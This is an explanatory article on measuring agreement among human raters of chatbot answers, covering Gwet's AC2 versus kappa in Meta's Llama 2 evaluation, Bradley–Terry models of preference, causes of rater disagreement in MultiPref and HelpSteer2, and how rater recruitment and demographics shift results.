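"Ties dropped" means keeping only the prompts on which both raters named a winner, here about 55 of every 100. This raises the score because it keeps 70% of the prompts on which the raters gave the same verdict but only 49% of the others, since either rater can remove a prompt by calling a tie. An evaluator who drops ties therefore reports agreement on the easier prompts, and should also report how many prompts were left.

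Real disagreements are more often between neighboring ratings than in this example, so merging can affect real scores differently. Under quadratic weights, a split between "about the same" and "A is slightly better" counts as almost no disagreement, but after merging it counts as complete disagreement. Merging also turns a split between "A is slightly better" and "A is much better" into complete agreement. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), which compares language models used in place of raters, uses the three-way version and reports both raw agreement and Fleiss's kappa.

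### What Meta reported

The helpfulness scores of 0.37 to 0.55 that Touvron and colleagues report are AC2 values. Scores were lower when the two systems had similar win rates, as with Llama 2-Chat 70B and ChatGPT. They were higher when there was a clearer winner, as with Llama 2-Chat 34B and Falcon 40B, where the Llama model won on more than 75% of prompts. Each comparison covered thousands of prompts, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the 0.18 gap between the lowest and highest scores.

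The safety scores are much higher, between 0.70 and 0.95 depending on the batch of ratings, with an average of 0.92 on Llama 2-Chat's answers. But for safety, raters saw one answer at a time and rated it on a five-point scale from "severe safety violations" to "no safety violations and very helpful". Comparing 0.92 with 0.37 therefore doesn't show that people agree more about safety than about helpfulness, because the question, the number of options and the share of ratings in each category all differed.

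Touvron and colleagues reasonably explain that subjective tasks usually get lower agreement scores than objective ones. They chose Gwet's AC2 because they found it "the most stable metric across different measurement scenarios". That stability is only partly an advantage, because AC2, like AC1, can stay high when ratings are concentrated in a few categories, even if raters can't tell the items apart.

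### Did raters agree more, or did the shares change?

The obvious explanation for the pattern in the helpfulness scores is that raters notice when one answer is plainly better, while small differences in taste decide the verdict when two answers are close. Alternatively, a clear winner may make the category shares lopsided, which can raise AC2 even if raters are no better at identifying the prompts on which the weaker system did well.

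The published win rates allow a rough test. If raters ignored the prompts and their individual ratings in the ChatGPT comparison had the published shares of 36% wins, 31.5% ties and 32.5% losses, AC1 on the three merged categories would be about 0. With 75% wins, and an assumed 15% ties and 10% losses, it would be 0.49. So lopsided shares alone could produce a large gap in AC1 on a three-way scale.

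On the seven-point scale their effect is smaller. The table below spreads the same totals over seven options. Starting with "much better" for Llama 2-Chat, the shares are 6, 12, 18, 31.5, 16.5, 10.5 and 5.5 percent for the close comparison, with ChatGPT, and 25, 30, 20, 15, 6, 3 and 1 percent for the clear one, with Falcon. Of these figures, only the win, tie and loss totals for ChatGPT and the rough win rate for Falcon come from Meta. The last two columns give the weighted kappa that would correspond to AC2 scores of 0.37 and 0.55, using pooled shares as Fleiss does.

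| Weights | AC2 of unrelated raters, close comparison | AC2 of unrelated raters, clear comparison | Kappa if AC2 is 0.37, close comparison | Kappa if AC2 is 0.55, clear comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Linear | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Quadratic | 0.52 | 0.63 | −0.32 | −0.21 |

With linear or quadratic weights, the change in shares raises the score of unrelated raters by about 0.1, a little over half the gap Meta found. But kappa is also higher in the clear comparison in every row, so on these assumptions both explanations are partly right.

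The quadratic row looks wrong because it implies that raters agreed less than they would have if they had ignored the prompts. Either Meta used other weights, or its raters chose the strong options more often than assumed here. If "much better" had been as common as "slightly better" in the ChatGPT comparison, raters whose choices were unrelated would score 0.30 with quadratic weights, and a score of 0.37 would reflect a little real agreement.

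Other assumptions can change the answer. Suppose half of all ratings in the Falcon comparison were "slightly better" for Llama 2-Chat, with shares of 5, 20, 50, 15, 7, 2 and 1 percent across the seven ratings. Raters whose choices were unrelated would then score 0.64 with linear weights, higher than Meta's actual raters scored.

Close comparisons can also raise AC2 by pushing ratings towards the middle of the scale. If the seven ratings have shares of 2, 6, 22, 40, 22, 6 and 2 percent, raters whose choices are unrelated still score 0.57 with linear weights. The separate ratings Meta collected for training show some sign of such a shift, since Touvron and colleagues found that "unsure" and "negligibly better" became more common as Llama 2-Chat improved. If the same happened in the ChatGPT comparison, the shift would have raised that comparison's score, and the low 0.37 would be stronger evidence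 of real disagreement.

As with two options, the result also depends on whether the team recorded ratings by system, as assumed above, or by side of the screen. Suppose they recorded them by side, and all three raters saw each pair in the same order. With linear weights, raters who favoured Llama 2-Chat without regard to the prompt would then score 0.33 in the close comparison and 0.34 in the clear one. Because these scores are almost the same, lopsided shares could not then explain the rise to 0.55.

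Most likely, raters did agree more when one system was clearly better, but the coefficient exaggerates how much more. This interpretation depends on plausible guesses about the shares.

### The safety scores and a classroom parallel

The case that agreement scores depend on how often raters use each rating is stronger for safety. Touvron and colleagues saw lower agreement scores on batches with many violations, such as Vicuna's, and higher ones on batches with few. They counted ratings of 1 or 2 as violations, and found them in about 4% of answers from Falcon and about 4% from Llama 2-Chat 34B.

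Suppose the ratings from 1 to 5 have shares of 1, 3, 6, 20 and 70 percent in a fairly safe batch of answers, and 10, 15, 15, 20 and 40 percent in an unsafe one. With quadratic weights, raters who ignored the answers and picked ratings at random in these proportions would get an AC2 of 0.85 on the safe batch and 0.20 on the unsafe one. An AC2 of 0.92 on the safe batch would then correspond to a kappa of 0.46, and an AC2 of 0.70 on the unsafe batch to a kappa of 0.62, so the safe batch would have the higher AC2 but the lower kappa. With linear weights, the same AC2 scores would correspond to kappas of 0.70 for the safe batch and 0.65 for the unsafe one, which are close. A lower AC2 on Vicuna's answers is therefore weak evidence that raters found them harder to judge.

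*A Multimodal Dataset of Student Oral Presentations with Sensors and Evaluation Data* (Becerra, Cobos and Daza, 2026) seems to show a similar pattern in marks for oral presentations, which it compared using AC2 with quadratic weights. Among 19 master's students, self-assessments agreed better with peers' marks (AC2 of 0.70) than with teachers' marks (0.55). But self-assessments correlated positively with teachers' marks (0.64) and negatively with peers' marks (−0.30).

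Becerra and colleagues note that peers tended to be generous regardless of the quality of the presentation. Students who also rated themselves highly would agree with these peers as measured by AC2, because both sets of marks are near the top of the scale, even if they disagreed about who had presented well. The correlation of −0.30 is very uncertain because there were so few students (95% confidence interval −0.67 to 0.18). Still, the paper draws opposite conclusions from the two statistics, saying in one place that self-assessments were closer to peers' marks and in another that they were closer to teachers'.

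### What would settle the question

To tell which of the two readings of the Llama 2 scores is right, readers would need the weights used in AC2 and the shares of the seven options for each pair of systems. They would also need to know whether those shares are by system or by side of the screen. They could then calculate weighted kappa from AC2, as in the table above. Raw agreement, preferably on both seven and three categories, would provide a check. Touvron and colleagues give none of this in their results or in their appendix on the human evaluation, and they name the statistic only as "AC1/2".

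The missing weights matter because the value of AC2 depends on them, and software doesn't settle which to use. Gwet (2019), in *Computing Chance-Corrected Agreement Coefficients (CAC)*, documents an R package in which the weights are optional and default to "unweighted". The manual also advises users to list any options that no rater chose, because the program otherwise counts only the ones that appear in the data. Another R function, *gwet_ac*, returns separate AC2 results for linear and quadratic weights.

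Recent papers are better about this. *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark for explanations in chemistry, specifies quadratic weights over all five categories of its quality scale. It cites the kappa paradox as its reason for using AC2, since its ratings cluster near the top of the scale. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) specify ordinal weights for human ratings of chatbot answers from 1 to 5, and report AC2 scores between 0.52 and 0.87 for agreement among their raters.

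The usual argument for AC2 doesn't mention that raters can score highly while ignoring the items. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a study of legal document recommendation, defends AC2 using a case in which 90% of ratings fall into one category. If the scale has five options and the remaining ratings are spread evenly, raters who assign ratings at random in these proportions would score 0.80, even with identity weights.

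*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports how often raters chose an answer as well as how well they agreed. On a yes-or-no question about whether an answer was complete, raters said yes only 11.8% of the time, with an AC1 of 0.846 and a kappa of 0.411. AC1's chance term is therefore 2 × 0.118 × 0.882 = 0.208, so the raters must have agreed on about 88% of answers. A rater who always said no would match the average rater about as often. For choices between two answers, the paper reports 72.1% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.421.

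## Why raters disagree when two answers are close

Suppose a fraction p of a large pool of raters prefers answer A to answer B. If two raters drawn at random from the pool judge the pair separately and can't call a tie, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This has the same form as kappa's chance term, but here p is for one prompt instead of the whole evaluation. If 90% of the pool prefers A, two raters agree 82% of the time. At 70% they agree 58% of the time, and at 55% about 51%, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses.

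The formula equals 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)². Because it squares the distance from an even split, a mild preference in the pool barely raises agreement. Moving from a 50–50 split to 60–40 adds two percentage points, while moving from 80–20 to 90–10 adds fourteen. Low agreement on a close pair is therefore weak evidence that raters were careless, because careful raters will also disagree often if their pool has no clear favorite.

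### From a quality gap to a probability

Researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model to connect p with how much better one answer is. The model gives each answer a single number for its quality and assumes that only the gap between the two numbers affects the choice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, a study of why raters disagree, write it as

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B)

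If answers A and B have quality scores r_A and r_B, the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), converts the gap r_A − r_B into the probability that a rater prefers A. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and each extra point multiplies the odds in favor of A by about 2.7. Researchers estimate the scores by finding the values that best fit people's choices.

| Quality gap | Probability of preferring A | Two raters agree | Three raters are unanimous |
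|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 4.60 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Even when 90% of raters prefer answer A, a group of three will split 2–1 on 27% of prompts. An evaluator who searches split votes for evenly matched answers will therefore also find many pairs where a large majority of raters would favor the same answer.

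### Close answers and close systems

Two systems can have equal win rates even if their answers differ in quality on every prompt. Suppose system A wins half the time in each of two evaluations. In the first, each rater has a 0.5 chance of preferring A on every prompt, so raw agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0. In the second, that chance is 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.1 on the other half, perhaps because A is better at recipes and B at cover letters. Raw agreement is then 0.82 and kappa is 0.64, although the overall win rate is the same.

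The link between p and kappa is exact when there are many prompts. Let m be the average of p, which is also A's win rate if there are no ties. Averaging p² + (1 − p)² over the prompts gives

raw agreement = 1 − 2m(1 − m) + 2 × (variance of p across prompts)

Chance agreement, as Scott and Fleiss define it, is 1 − 2m(1 − m), so the usual correction gives

kappa = (variance of p across prompts) / [m(1 − m)]

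The denominator is the largest variance p could have with the same average, which occurs when all raters in the pool agree on every prompt. Kappa therefore measures how much the prompts differ in which answer raters favor, relative to that maximum.

The agreement scores in the Llama 2 paper were lowest for systems with similar win rates. To the extent that those scores reflect real agreement, they suggest that Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT often wrote similarly appealing answers to the same prompt. Similar win rates alone would not imply this.

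### Unsure raters and divided raters

Raters may split evenly between two answers (p = 0.5) because they all find them about equally good and pick more or less at random, or because half firmly prefer short answers and half firmly prefer long ones. In both cases, two raters agree half the time and three are unanimous a quarter of the time. If each rater judges the pair only once, adding more raters doesn't help distinguish the cases, because the votes still split evenly in both. The Bradley–Terry model also gives the two answers equal scores in both cases.

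Asking the same raters again, after they have had time to forget their first choice, helps show whether they were unsure or firmly divided. Unsure raters will repeat their choice about half the time, and firmly divided raters will nearly always repeat it. In most pools, disagreement presumably comes from both. If half the raters choose A 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time, two different raters will agree 50% of the time on average, but a rater will repeat their own earlier choice 68% of the time. Evaluators rarely collect second ratings, perhaps because a repeat costs as much as a rating on a new prompt.

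*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well chatbots handle emotional conversations, provides a small example. Eleven people talked with chatbots and, for each turn, compared three replies: the chatbot's original, a second attempt that took their wishes into account, and one they had written themselves. In a pilot, three raters tried to predict these choices for seven of the conversations, one of which was a rater's own. Weeks after making their choices, that rater predicted them correctly on 60% of pairs, slightly below their 64% for other people's conversations.

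A rater with stable preferences should have come much closer to 100%. One conversation isn't enough to show how common this inconsistency is, but it shows that some of what looks like disagreement between raters may also be inconsistency within a single rater.

An even split can mean that every rater is unsure or that the raters are divided into two groups with opposite preferences. "Tie" is a fair description of the first case, but in the second, either answer would disappoint half the users, and the verdict depends on which group has more raters in the sample.

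Disagreement between raters also matters when developers train a chatbot on the ratings. They usually begin by training a reward model, a program that learns from raters' choices how to score new answers. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favored one answer about as strongly when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed, even when the training data included every individual rating instead of the majority verdict. Their alternative gives each answer a range of scores to represent different users' opinions. It was better at recognizing the pairs on which people disagreed, with an improvement of 0.16 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

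### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two collections of training data. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and could prefer either answer slightly or significantly, or call a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters reviewed both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs but scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. A higher score counted as a preference, and a lead of two points or more counted as a significant preference.

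Raters preferred different answers on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Occasional slips could produce percentages this high. If 90% of the pool preferred the same answer on every pair, four raters would disagree on 34% of pairs and three raters on 27%. The comparison is rough because it ignores ties and the exclusion of slight preferences. Still, the frequency of disagreement is weak evidence that people have different tastes, and the case for different tastes has to rest on what they disagreed about.

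To find out why raters disagree, the research team read 100 disagreements from each dataset and identified ten reasons, which they grouped into four classes. A disagreement can have several reasons, so the percentages in each column add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Reason | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
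| Style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusing as beyond the chatbot's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, inventions or broken output | 14% | 24% |

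Length is the most common reason for disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift necklace. One answer discussed factors such as style in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. The two answers are clearly different, but they count as close because the pool of raters has no clear favorite.

Raters can also disagree because a prompt has more than one reasonable reading. In one HelpSteer2 prompt, a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer was a speech by the server about its own virtues, and the other showed a command line ready for input. A rater who has one of these readings in mind will probably mark the other answer down.

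Even factual mistakes can divide raters, because some miss a mistake and others notice it but consider it minor. Only this kind of disagreement might have a right answer that more time or expertise would reveal.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than rater error, with more than 75% involving factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. The strength of the ratings supports this conclusion. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who significantly preferred it. Raters who found the answers nearly equal would more likely have chosen a tie or a slight preference. However, a confident rating can still be careless, and these raters did not have to show that they would give the same rating again.

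The classification has two weaknesses. First, the three members of the research team who assigned the reasons often differed on them. On 50 new disagreements from each dataset, their kappa for choosing exactly the same set of reasons was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Second, they classified only pairs on which raters had disagreed. Two chatbots' answers nearly always differ somewhat in length, so someone looking for a reason for a disagreement will often settle on length. A stronger test would also classify pairs on which raters agreed and check whether differences in length were less common there.

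### How often raters agree on side-by-side choices

Recent studies find agreement well above chance in some comparisons and close to chance in others. Zhang and colleagues report a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref. This is low, given that quadratic weights penalize small disagreements only lightly. With these weights, kappa is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the pairs of answers. About a quarter of the variation therefore came from the answers, and the rest came from differences between raters or from individual raters' inconsistency.

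Agreement was lower still in the AttuneBench pilot. The three pairs of raters agreed on 61.2%, 49.1% and 62.6% of comparisons, with kappas of 0.21, −0.02 and 0.23. The average agreement, 57.6%, is what the agreement formula would give if raters split 70–30 on every comparison. By the same calculation, the 72.1% agreement in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* corresponds to an 83–17 split.

Lubrano and colleagues attribute the low scores to genuine disagreement about preferences, but their raters were guessing the user's preferences rather than giving their own. Their guesses were right on 50%, 72% and 63% of comparisons, so some of the disagreement must come from one rater reading the user better than another. The sample is also small, so the gap between 49% and 62% could be largely due to chance. Seven conversations of at least five turns, with three comparisons per turn, give over 100 comparisons,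 and comparisons among the same three replies are not independent.

In the pilot, the first rater's guesses were right only half the time. If the raters' mistakes had been unrelated, this rater would have agreed with each of the others on about 50% of comparisons, but agreed with the second on 61%. The two may have shared an idea of a good reply that the users did not share, in which case some of this modest agreement was on the wrong answer.

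The same raters agreed more often, on 71% to 77% of items (kappa 0.38 to 0.51), when they predicted the user's answers to yes-or-no questions about how the chatbot should have behaved. Raters have less room to differ over how much each quality matters when the question is about one specific behavior rather than which reply is better overall.

Meng and Chen (2026) report a higher score in *PsyAgent*, which describes a method for making a chatbot play a character with a given personality. Three raters read a description of a character and two dialogues, one produced with the method and one without it, and chose the dialogue that fitted the character better. They could not choose a tie. Over 90 pairs of dialogues, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.52. If raters chose each system about equally often, two raters agreed on about 76% of pairs on average, and all three agreed on roughly 64%.

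Two features of this test could have raised agreement. Raters compared both dialogues with a written description, so they had less need to rely on their own tastes. The dialogues also differed noticeably. On a seven-point scale for staying in character, those produced with the method averaged 4.91 and the others 4.07. That fits the idea that larger gaps make agreement easier, but the tasks and raters in *PsyAgent* and *AttuneBench* differ too much for a comparison of their scores to test it.

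### How often raters agree on single answers

A rater can also judge one answer at a time, as Meta's raters did for safety. High agreement on such ratings does not mean the same people would agree on which of two good answers is better.

HelpSteer2 is a mixed case, since raters saw both answers but scored each separately. Zhang and colleagues give a kappa of 0.389 for it, again with quadratic weights. They included all the ratings. The first public version of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with the most disagreement, so agreement calculated from it would have been higher.

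For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), professional script writers wrote conversations between a user and an assistant, and models then wrote their own versions of individual turns. Five raters judged how closely each version matched the writer's turn in content and style, and whether it was a reasonable way to continue the conversation. All five agreed on about 25% of items, and the average kappa was 0.33. None of these ratings is a preference between two chatbots.

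The study included two controls, a random reply and a paraphrase of the writer's own turn. Raters agreed most on these, and their agreement was lower and about equal across the ordinary models. Subasic and colleagues take this as a sign that the raters did their work well. We would also expect this result if agreement depends on how clear the case is, because a random reply is plainly a bad match and a paraphrase is plainly a good one.

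A language model scored the same items, and its agreement with the most common human rating was lower when the raters were divided. Agreement was 0.63 on items where all five raters gave the same rating and 0.34 on items where only two gave the most common one. The raters' disagreement therefore seems to reflect something about the items and not just lapses of attention, which would have affected easy and hard items alike.

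In a pilot, the team asked raters which of two replies was more reasonable. Raters struggled to choose when both replies made sense, so the team switched to a yes-or-no question about one reply. They concluded that forcing a choice between two reasonable replies adds noise and lowers agreement. This is the most direct support for the idea that close pairs cause disagreement, although the paper gives no agreement figures from the pilot.

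Rating one item at a time does not always produce more agreement, however. Meng and Chen also had their raters score each dialogue from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the dialogues, was between 0.56 and 0.65 for the average of three raters' scores. For a single rater, this corresponds to 0.30 to 0.38, below the alpha of 0.52 for the choice between two dialogues. The comparison is reasonable because, for a choice between two options, alpha also measures this share for a single rater.

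### Nine raters who almost always agreed

These scores look low beside those in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, September 2026), in which nine raters scored 300 single answers from 0 to 100. The answers covered facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing, and came from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards. The correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.967, and the lowest was 0.939.

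Raters' scores may correlate strongly because the answers vary widely in quality. The correlation depends on how much the answers differ in quality compared with how much raters disagree about each one. If some answers are correct and others are gibberish, even imprecise raters will put them in much the same order.

Tiwari does not report the spread of the human scores, but other figures in the paper limit how large it could be. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored the same 300 answers an average of 9.5 points higher than the raters did. The confidence interval for that average, 7.0 to 12.0, implies that the differences had a standard deviation of about 22 points. Because the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.34, the standard deviation of the human scores can't have been much more than 23 points.

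A correlation of 0.967 means that raters' individual deviations were about 0.18 times as large as the spread in quality, or about 4 points. With the same spread in quality, raters with a correlation of 0.33 would deviate by about 33 points. The wide range of quality raises the correlation but does not explain it by itself. These raters must also have been very precise, even on writing tasks, where people usually differ. Perhaps GPT-2's failures were so plain that the right score for most answers was obvious. The paper describes the ratings as independent but does not say who the raters were or how they prepared, which makes the result hard to judge.

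Suppose the same nine people had compared answers in pairs, with individual deviations of 4.3 points that follow a bell curve. If the quality of the answers also followed a bell curve, two raters would agree on the better of two random answers about 92% of the time. They would agree 90% of the time on answers 10 points apart, 67% on answers 5 points apart, and 53% on answers 2 points apart.

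## Who the raters are and what they are told

The last section used p for the share of raters who prefer answer A. For the same two answers, p may change if the evaluator hires different raters or words the question differently.

### Recruiting, testing and removing raters

Some raters are crowdworkers, who take short paid tasks on an online platform. Others are screened experts, who have passed a test or shown some knowledge of the subject. Contractors follow a developer's own guidelines, often for longer periods than crowdworkers. Researchers sometimes rate the answers themselves, which is cheap, but they may care about the result.

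Meta gave candidates four tests. The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing answers, and candidates had to match Meta's criteria 80% of the time. In the third, candidates graded and ranked answers to 31 questions that members of Meta's team had already judged, and passed if they agreed with the team on more than 26. In the fourth, they wrote answers to at least six prompts, and the team marked those answers by hand.

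The 31-question test selects partly for skill and partly for taste. If the questions are independent, a candidate who shares the team's view on 90% of such questions has about an 81% chance of passing, compared with about 2% for one who shares it on 70%. Raters chosen this way will agree with one another more than the public would, because most of the people who would have disagreed failed the test.

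It isn't clear whether the raters in the Llama 2 evaluation took these tests. Meta describes the tests in its account of collecting training data, as a way to choose people for "different data collection tasks", which may or may not include the evaluation. In describing the evaluation, Meta doesn't say how it chose the raters. If the raters had also provided the preferences Meta used to train Llama 2-Chat, that model had an advantage over ChatGPT.

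Some evaluators also remove raters during the study. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used a language model to check each conversation for one-word messages, repeated pasting and sudden changes of topic. Flagged raters got advice on how to improve, and those with three warnings had to leave. This affected under 1.6% of the sample, so it can't have changed the results much. The check catches only visible laziness, so a rater who chats attentively and then picks a winner at random would pass.

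### Experts and crowdworkers judging the same answers

To measure how the choice of rater pool affects results, an evaluator needs two pools to rate the same answers. In MultiPref, one of the datasets of training preferences from the last section, two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Its creators assumed that raters within a group don't vary and left the question for later work. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by one independent researcher, takes up that question.

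The assumption fails because the two experts on a comparison disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, which makes it hard to say what "the experts" thought. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons (27.6%) where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these comparisons. This includes 9.2% where the two pools named opposite winners and 14.4% where one pool called a tie and the other picked a winner.

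Jha found something similar in MT-Bench, a 2023 set of chatbot test questions with 3,355 human votes. The benchmark's authors and a group of recruited experts had both rated 292 items. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose different labels 30.5% of the time and opposite winners 8.5% of the time. The second figure rests on only about 21 items, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 12%. Unanimity may also mean less here than in MultiPref, because 84% of items passed the filter, compared with 28% in MultiPref, perhaps because many items had only one rater from a group.

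To use the full set of MultiPref comparisons, an evaluator has to decide how to handle disagreements between the two raters in a pool. One way is to rank the labels and use the higher-ranked one, but the results depend heavily on the ranking.

| Rule for a split pool in MultiPref | Labels differ | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| None needed (2,885 unanimous comparisons) | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| Any split counts as a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% |
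| B beats tie, tie beats A | 36.6% | 9.4% |
| A beats tie, tie beats B | 49.8% | 16.8% |
| A beats B, B beats tie | 44.9% | 29.8% |

The last rule produces so many reversals because it counts mild disagreement as opposition. Suppose both experts choose B while the crowdworkers split between A and B. The rule records the crowdworkers' verdict as A, so the two pools have opposite winners even though three of the four raters chose B. This happens often because raters in MultiPref chose B 1.78 times as often as A.

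Jha argues that 9.2% is a lower bound because unanimous comparisons are easier. The 2.5% in the table describes the same comparisons, about 265 of them, but as a share of 10,461 rather than 2,885.

### How much of the gap comes from expertise?

These results are less damning than they look, because four people from a single pool would also disagree. Two pairs of raters with the same tastes would produce different labels fairly often, though Jha doesn't report how often.

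Suppose experts and crowdworkers are really one pool of raters. On half the comparisons, 80% of raters prefer one answer, 10% prefer the other and 10% call a tie. On the other half, the split is 40%, 30% and 30%. Two random raters then agree on half of all comparisons, and two random pairs are both unanimous on 27.6%. Both figures match what Jha found. When both pairs are unanimous, their labels differ 18% of the time, including 7.5% where they name opposite winners.

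Much of the 23.6% and most of the 9.2% could therefore have arisen even if expertise made no difference. Other invented splits give somewhat different numbers, and the real crowdworkers may have agreed with one another more or less than the experts did. A better test would compare how often an expert agrees with a crowdworker to how often two experts or two crowdworkers agree. If mixed pairs agreed clearly less often than both kinds of matched pair, the two groups would differ in taste. MultiPref includes each rater's label, so anyone could run this test.

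There is some evidence that the crowdworker and expert pools aren't interchangeable. Jha had three language models judge 2,500 of the comparisons in both orders. When a model gave the same verdict both times, it matched the crowdworkers' majority more often than the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. If the pools were interchangeable, this gap should be close to zero. The gap was smaller, at 2.2 to 4.3 points, on the measure Jha had committed to beforehand, which keeps all the comparisons, and for two of the three models the confidence interval reached zero.

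Crowdworkers might be more consistent than experts, which would make their majority easier to match, so even a solid gap wouldn't show that experts want different things from a chatbot. Jha first attributed the gap to noisy labels, but withdrew that explanation because it predicted a bigger gap for steadier models, which in fact had smaller ones.

In the Llama 2 scores, agreement was lower for systems with similar win rates. Jha sorted the MultiPref comparisons by the difference in quality between the two models. The pools' labels differed on 48.1% of comparisons between closely matched models, 50.3% in the middle group and 51.4% between models far apart. If close systems caused disagreement, these figures should fall as the difference in quality grows.

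This is weak evidence against a general rule. The percentages are near 50 because they include split pools, where a tie-breaking rule decides the label, and that adds noise to all three groups. Sorting the comparisons by the difference between the two answers would also be more informative, since models that are far apart can still give similar answers.

Despite all this, both pools put the six models in the same order, though that depends a good deal on there being only six.

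### Age, ethnicity and politics

Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies and so has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of raters matters. Their project, HUMAINE, covered 28 models and recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK, paying them £9 an hour. They balanced the sample across 22 groups defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chatted about any topic with two anonymous models, sending both the same messages. After at least three turns, the participant chose a winner or a tie.

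Model rankings varied most with the raters' age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Older raters also declared ties slightly more often, at 12.5% compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

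An average shift of 2.8 places may reflect only a small change in preferences, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart. Chance alone would also shift ranks, but it probably doesn't explain the age result, because sampling error should have affected ethnic and political groups at least as much, and their ranks moved half as far.

A more serious problem is that participants chose their own topics. If younger participants asked about games and older ones about medication, a model could rank differently in the two groups even if everyone would have judged any given answer the same way. Because no two raters judged the same conversation, HUMAINE shows that people of different ages had different experiences with the models, but it can't show that they have different tastes in answers or report inter-rater reliability.

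The distinction may not matter much to someone choosing a chatbot, but under either explanation the mix of raters affects a published win rate. Suppose raters under 35 prefer system A in 60% of comparisons and raters over 55 prefer it in 45%, with no ties. In a pool made up of these two groups, A's win rate is 57% if 80% of the raters are from the younger group and 48% if 80% are from the older one. Petrova and colleagues correct for this with post-stratification, which weights each group's estimated preferences by its share of the census population. This method can only correct for characteristics that the evaluator recorded. It also assumes that people over 55 who do online studies resemble those who don't, which seems doubtful for questions about chatbots.

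Results for smaller groups rest on few votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a later version of HUMAINE, with 174,000 votes on 33 models, and keeps only 15 of the models so that each group has enough comparisons. Even then, one ethnic group supplied only 1,392 votes, an average of 13 for each of the 105 pairs of models. If a group were evenly divided on a pair, 13 voters from it would still split 9–4 or more unevenly about a quarter of the time.

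### What the question asks for

HUMAINE also asked its participants to compare the two models on four qualities. Participants called a tie in 65% of comparisons for "trust, ethics and safety", 32% to 39% (depending on age) for how well the model did the task, and 17% to 20% for communication style. When choosing an overall winner, they called a tie only 10% of the time.

So people often had an overall favorite even when they saw no difference on a given quality. Petrova and colleagues suggest that safety rarely comes up in ordinary conversation, which is consistent with 71.5% of the conversations being requests for information. Small differences can also add up in an overall judgment, and that judgment may reflect differences that none of the separate questions cover. Or raters may feel they should pick a winner because they were asked for one.

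Asking separate questions can also cause problems, because raters may not understand the words as the evaluator does. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues gave 20 people at the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS written definitions of ten qualities and had them judge texts on each. Participants had trouble telling readability from fluency and comprehensibility from understandability. In interviews afterwards, 45% said they found it hard to decide whether a text was honest. Some associated honesty with emotion, and some said they would need to know what the author intended.

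Meta's single question also included honesty but didn't define it. The published question has no instruction on whether raters should look anything up. A rater who checks a date may reject an answer that another rater prefers because it reads well.

The question gives no weights for helpfulness and safety either, though Meta told the people who wrote training answers to put harmlessness ahead of being informative. In one of Meta's safety prompts, a user asks how to start a car without a key. Llama 2-Chat refused and suggested a locksmith, while PaLM gave instructions. A rater who puts safety first will choose the refusal, but one who has locked their keys in the house may well choose PaLM's answer. If a side-by-side test included that prompt, telling raters which to put first would probably settle most of the disagreement. It would also determine which answer won, so readers need to know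 what the raters were told.

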